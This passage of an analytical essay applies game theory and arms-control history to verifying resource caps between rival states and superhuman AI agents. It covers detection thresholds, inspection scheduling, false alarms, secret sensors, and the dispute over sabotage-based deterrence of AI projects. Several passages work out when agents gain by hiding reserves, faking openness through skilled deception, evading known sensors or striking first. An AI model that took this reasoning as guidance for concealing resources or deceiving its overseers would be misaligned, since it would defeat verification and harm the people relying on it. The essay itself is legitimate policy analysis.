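If *G* is nine times *L*, the parties need a detection probability above 0.9 to deter hiding. This could be the case for a reserve large enough to win a conflict outright, when the only penalty for discovery is losing the reserve. If *L* is nine times *G*, a probability above 0.1 is enough. This could be the case for a small reserve whose discovery would end an agreement worth far more. A seeker with a 50% chance of finding either reserve would deter a party from hiding the small one but not the large one.

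A discovery counts towards *p* only if it comes before the reserve could win the conflict, and it hurts the cheat only if the rival responds. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through both conditions for two countries that agree to pause AI development. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if it escapes detection, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes too. *G* is then 0.7 and *L* is 1.5, so the countries need a detection probability of about 32% to deter cheating. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration.

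At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A search just good enough to deter a rival that calculates carefully gives little protection against one that misjudges the odds or values victory more than anyone realised.

The penalty for cheating can also disappear. Gan reran the example with much higher risks, giving an immediate race between the two countries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leading country would then rather keep waiting than resume, even after catching its rival cheating, so no amount of monitoring would deter the rival. The threat to resume became believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous.

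### Repeated inspections and false alarms

If each inspection independently has a 10% chance of finding the reserve, inspectors need 22 inspections for a 90% chance of finding it. But if they inspect once a month and the reserve is ready to use after six months, they have only a 47% chance of finding it in time. If there is a 50% chance that their methods can't detect the reserve at all where it is hidden, no number of inspections can raise the total chance of finding it above 50%.

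The time available to detect a secret project may also shrink. In Gan's example, a secret project launched at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a project launched two years later needs only 5.7 months, and monitoring has to be about twice as intensive to deter it. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, this would happen after about 32 months.

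Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months and require 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start. If the two were exactly equal, a secret advance would put the cheater ahead immediately, and the outcome would depend on how long a lead it needed to win. Two superhuman agents with equal caps may be in that position.

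Inspectors also have to choose when to visit. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the mathematics of this choice to Dresher and Kuhn, who studied it in the early 1960s with Cold War arms agreements in mind. If inspectors always came, the host would comply and the visits would seem wasteful, but if they never came, the host would cheat, so the stable solution is for both sides to choose at random. If a visit always exposes cheating, the inspectors come with probability *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*), which equals the earlier threshold.

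In Dresher's version, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends, the inspectors have a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the host can count them. If a treaty allows three visits a year and the third comes in September, the host can cheat safely until January. The parties could avoid this by leaving the number of visits open.

A cheat will break the cap where detection is least likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore puts a system's chance of catching a violation at roughly that of its least effective part. If inspectors catch 99% of violations at declared sites but find only 5% of hidden sites, the system's chance of catching a violation is close to 5%.

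False alarms make honesty less attractive. If an honest agent has a chance *f* of suffering the penalty by mistake, the parties need a detection probability of at least

(*G* + *fL*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

When *L* is nine times *G*, a 10% risk of wrongful punishment raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.19. When *G* is nine times *L*, the same risk raises it only from 0.9 to 0.91. A heavy penalty lets the parties manage with a weaker search, but it also means that the risk of wrongful punishment raises the threshold more.

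The usual remedy for false alarms is to follow each alarm with a closer inspection. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) applies this to a search for nuclear warheads on satellites. The inspection craft would have a 90% chance of finding a single warhead in a constellation and would wrongly flag one innocent case in 1,000. That would produce at most about ten false alarms, and another craft could check each one by approaching to about half a kilometre. On the ground, inspectors usually need the host's permission to take a closer look.

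### If hiding prevails

If a seeker had only a 1% chance of finding a hidden stock, the penalty would have to be more than 99 times the gain to deter cheating. A cap on total stocks would then be practically impossible to check. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, inspectors would monitor only the computing power that owners chose to show them.

Narrower limits could still work. Inspectors could check how declared sites use their computers, and the parties could limit production as long as factories remained harder to hide than what they make.

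*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the great powers limited large warships between the world wars. These ships took years to build in shipyards where spies could see them. The powers could not agree on limits for armies or air forces, because they could quickly call up reservists and convert civilian aircraft factories to military use. The naval treaties restrained warship building for over a decade, but the powers continued to arm in other ways. Two agents that capped only the resources they could count might likewise put more effort into resources that were harder to track.

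They would also remain unsure of each other's strength. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets, choose how much to arm, and then bargain. Each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

A simplified example with only one hider shows why. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units of energy. By fighting, the hider would get 2 units without a secret reserve or 6 with one, and a reserve costs 1 unit to build. The seeker has to make an offer without knowing whether the reserve exists:

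- If the seeker were sure that there was no reserve, it would offer 2. The hider would then do better to build one and fight.
- If the seeker were sure that there was a reserve, it would offer 6. The hider could then accept without having built anything.

Neither belief can last, so both agents have to be unpredictable. If the seeker gets 1 unit from fighting a hider with a reserve, the incentives balance when the hider builds a reserve four times in seven and the seeker makes the low offer one time in four. They then fight one time in seven. On average, the hider ends up with 5 units and the seeker with 4. The remaining unit is lost to reserves and fighting, and a cap they could check would save it.

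*Strategic militarization, deterrence and wars* (2007) also predicts occasional wars. In its model, unless the losses from war are very small or very large, countries vary among low armament, high armament and a level chosen to deter attack, and wars sometimes occur between countries with different levels. Wars in the model become rarer as extra arms have more influence on who wins, so a more powerful hidden reserve does not necessarily make conflict more likely.

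Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *Known Unknowns* that the threat of preventive war deters a state from making an investment that would shift the balance of power, provided its rivals can see the investment. If they cannot, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result once it is too late to prevent. Rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. An agent that has kept to the cap could therefore be attacked because it cannot prove its compliance.

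An agent that opens its sites might not reassure its rival, because the rival could suspect a staged display, as Geist and Blumenthal warn. Suppose the rival starts with even odds that the agent is honest, and that an honest agent would pass a guided tour 99% of the time. If a cheat would pass 90% of the time, a successful tour raises the rival's confidence only from 50% to 52%. If a cheat would pass just 10% of the time, it rises to 91%. Openness therefore reassures a rival only if it is hard to fake, and superhuman skill at deception would make it easier to fake. Geist and Blumenthal expect states in such a world to feel insecure and spend more on vigilance, because they know they can't see what the enemy is hiding.

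### If finding prevails

If detection prevails, the parties could check a cap on total stocks, but sensors that find illegal stocks also find legal ones, which an enemy could attack. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state can arm secretly and the other can respond with an attack or an arms build-up. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If τ is the chance that monitoring reveals cheating, an agreement is possible only when some value satisfies

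τ<sub>min</sub> ≤ τ ≤ τ<sub>max</sub>

where τ<sub>min</sub> is the least that deters cheating and τ<sub>max</sub> is the most that the monitored state can safely allow. If the temptation to cheat is strong and inspections reveal many other secrets, τ<sub>min</sub> exceeds τ<sub>max</sub> and no agreement works.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only cheating, an agreement would always be possible, even if a cheat could arm quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. With near-perfect monitoring, a breach would leave both sides no worse off than if they had never made an agreement. This may not hold for a cap that requires the parties to destroy existing stocks, because the honest party would face the breach with less than it had before.

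Their example of Iraq shows how the trade-off can lead to war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work but also protected Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

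Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at those sensitive sites. Senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, his officials discussed whether further access would endanger the regime, which supports Coe and Vaynman's explanation. Refusing to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, unless the inspection would reveal nothing else of value.

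American and Soviet negotiators eased the same conflict in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. It later devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Proofs that reveal only compliance would serve the same purpose for warheads and AI training.

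If remote sensors could find everything without the host's help, an agreement would expose no further secrets, but each agent's stock would be open to attack with or without one. Suppose an agent has 100 sites and an attack destroys each known site 95% of the time. If its rival knows where all of them are, about five survive. If the rival knows where only half are, about 52 survive, which may be enough to retaliate. Both agents might therefore prefer a cap that reveals how much each has but not where it is, as when a rival counts missile submarines in port but loses track of them at sea.

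Better analysis can make that separation harder. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. Records of chip use could confirm that neither country had broken the rules. Combined with satellite images and data on hiring and deliveries, those records could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. A rival could store the records and learn more from them later, with better AI.

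Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. A party that fears spying shares less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival then demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis helps detect cheating, but it can also speed up this loop. The argument seems stronger for superhuman agents, which could draw more conclusions from the same records. Daley proposes designing each monitoring channel so that the inspected party can verify exactly what the channel reveals, but he says that whether this would work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

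The parties also have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments, not results from seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Two agents using the formula for when cheating is worthwhile could still have such an argument, because they could agree about *p* but disagree about *G* and *L*.

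### If the outcome depends on size

If large stocks are easy to find and small ones are not, a cap can hold as long as the largest stock that an agent can hide is too small to decide a conflict. Suppose each agent may hold *C* units, and an agent needs *k* times as much as its rival to win. The cap is safe if the largest stock that an agent can hide is smaller than

(*k* − 1) × *C*

If *k* is 1.5, a cap of 1,000 units can tolerate a hidden reserve of almost 500, while a cap of 100 units can tolerate only about 50. A stricter cap therefore requires a search that can find smaller reserves. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that limiting a capable state to 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than limiting it to none, because cheating would change the balance of power less. With computing power, a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add 1% to a stock capped at 10 million but double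 one capped at 100,000.

The rule works best for resources whose value depends on having more of them than a rival does. It doesn't fit biological weapons, which can do great harm in tiny amounts, or hidden factories, which keep adding to the stock.

A cheater can also choose how much to hide, which affects both its gain and its risk. The table uses invented figures for a resource that becomes easier to find as the hidden stock grows.

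| Hidden reserve, as a share of the cap | Gain compared with the penalty | Detection probability needed | Actual detection probability | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 times | 1% | 2% | No |
| 10% | 0.2 times | 17% | 10% | Yes |
| 50% | 4 times | 80% | 90% | No |
| 100% | 9 times | 90% | 99% | No |

The tempting reserve here is a mid-sized one, of about 10%. A seeker that put all its resources into making sure it found the largest stocks would leave that temptation in place. The parties could improve detection of reserves of about 10%, or double the penalty, which would lower the detection probability needed to deter hiding a reserve of that size to 9%. They could also raise the cap, so that the same hidden stock mattered less.

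### The dispute over deterring rival AI projects

A current disagreement about AI policy depends largely on how much rivals can see. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could produce a system capable of dominating the world. The sabotage could involve insiders, cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

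*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival states are already in a standoff maintained by the threat of sabotage, because spying on a rival's AI project and disabling it are relatively easy. Satellites could see a huge data centre, and burying one would make construction take three to five times as long. According to the paper, a treaty to halt AI development would be ineffective without verification, since each side would fear the other's secret work. It recommends that states prepare cyberattacks, make clear what would provoke them, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

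A reply published as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) accepts much of this logic but doubts that rivals can see enough. It gives four reasons:

- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost much less than its American rivals.
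- Progress could come faster than spies can report it and governments can respond.
- Many laboratories at many sites are harder to watch than one large project.
- The spying itself could provoke a conflict, especially if it also helps the spy's own country catch up.

Missing a real breakthrough could let a rival win, but a false alarm could be just as dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Fearing that the other might make such a mistake, each side might decide to strike first.

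The formula shows that the disagreement depends largely on the probability of detection. Suppose a country would lose as much from sabotage as it would gain from success, so that *G* equals *L* and deterrence works only if that probability is above 50%. Someone who estimates it at 80% can rely on the threat of sabotage, while someone who estimates it at 30% will expect countries to race anyway and will want better ways to observe them before anyone relies on that threat.

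The reply is a weaker objection to a resource cap than to MAIM. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity far more easily than they can learn what it runs. Capacity is all they need to know to check a cap on computing power, while MAIM requires them to judge how close the rival is to success.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe say they think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are closely intertwined. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as separate hardware, that make military AI recognisable. This would help inspectors sort the computers they can see, but it would not reveal hidden ones.

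Katzke and Futerman (2024) question whether a state would gain from cheating. They argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is so likely to end in war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy that each state would rather hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. Each state should then hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of complying. With these payoffs, verification can be far from perfect because it only has to provide that much confidence.

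This argument only partly applies to superhuman agents under a resource cap. An agent might fear building a successor it cannot control, but a hidden stock of chips or energy would not endanger its owner in that way. *G* would probably still be positive, and the agents would need a search good enough to outweigh it.

### What secret sensors might have seen

An agent may not know the detection probability that it faces, because its rival has good reason to conceal its best sensors. Suppose the hider thinks there is a 20% chance that the seeker has a secret sensor that would find the reserve 95% of the time. Without that sensor, the seeker would find it only 5% of the time. The hider should then expect discovery with a probability of

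0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

That is enough to deter cheating if *L* is nine times *G*, even if the sensor does not exist. A seeker could deter a cautious hider with a rumour. It could not deter a hider that had never considered that such a sensor might exist, and the effect would weaken if no one caught a cheat for years.

A seeker that finds a reserve has to decide whether to reveal its evidence. If it does, the hider may work out which sensor found the reserve and build the next reserve to evade that sensor. If the seeker stays silent, it can keep watching, but the hider suffers no penalty and other potential cheats learn nothing from the case. Coe and Vaynman call a version of this problem the disclosure dilemma.

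Schram (2020) finds that greater secret ability can leave its owner worse off. In the model, a rival can slow a rising state's growth through low-level attacks. The rising state doesn't know how effective those attacks would be, so it cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking them or a war. Greater ability can hurt the rival because the rising state responds in ways that make the rival's secret less useful. The model concerns secret means of disruption rather than detection, but a secret sensor could similarly leave an agent unsure how large a reserve it can safely build.

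The greater danger comes from an agent that already has a reserve. If it suspects that its rival has found the reserve and plans to destroy it, it may decide to use it first. Suppose the agent values continued peace at 90, striking first at 60 and suffering the first strike at 10. It will prefer to strike once it thinks the chance of an imminent attack exceeds

(90 − 60) ÷ (90 − 10) = 37.5%

Its rival may be making the same calculation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that beliefs matter more than facts here. A state could attack because it fears that a rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if a disarming attack is technically impossible. Similarly, two agents could go to war because each fears the other will soon have a sensor that makes such an attack possible, even if neither has one.

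A rumoured sensor could therefore keep one agent from building a reserve but push another into using the one it has. An amnesty that let agents declare a reserve and give it up without penalty could make such use less likely. But if the amnesty were always available, an agent could keep a reserve until it feared discovery and then confess. The parties might therefore offer amnesty only when the cap began or after they announced a new sensor.
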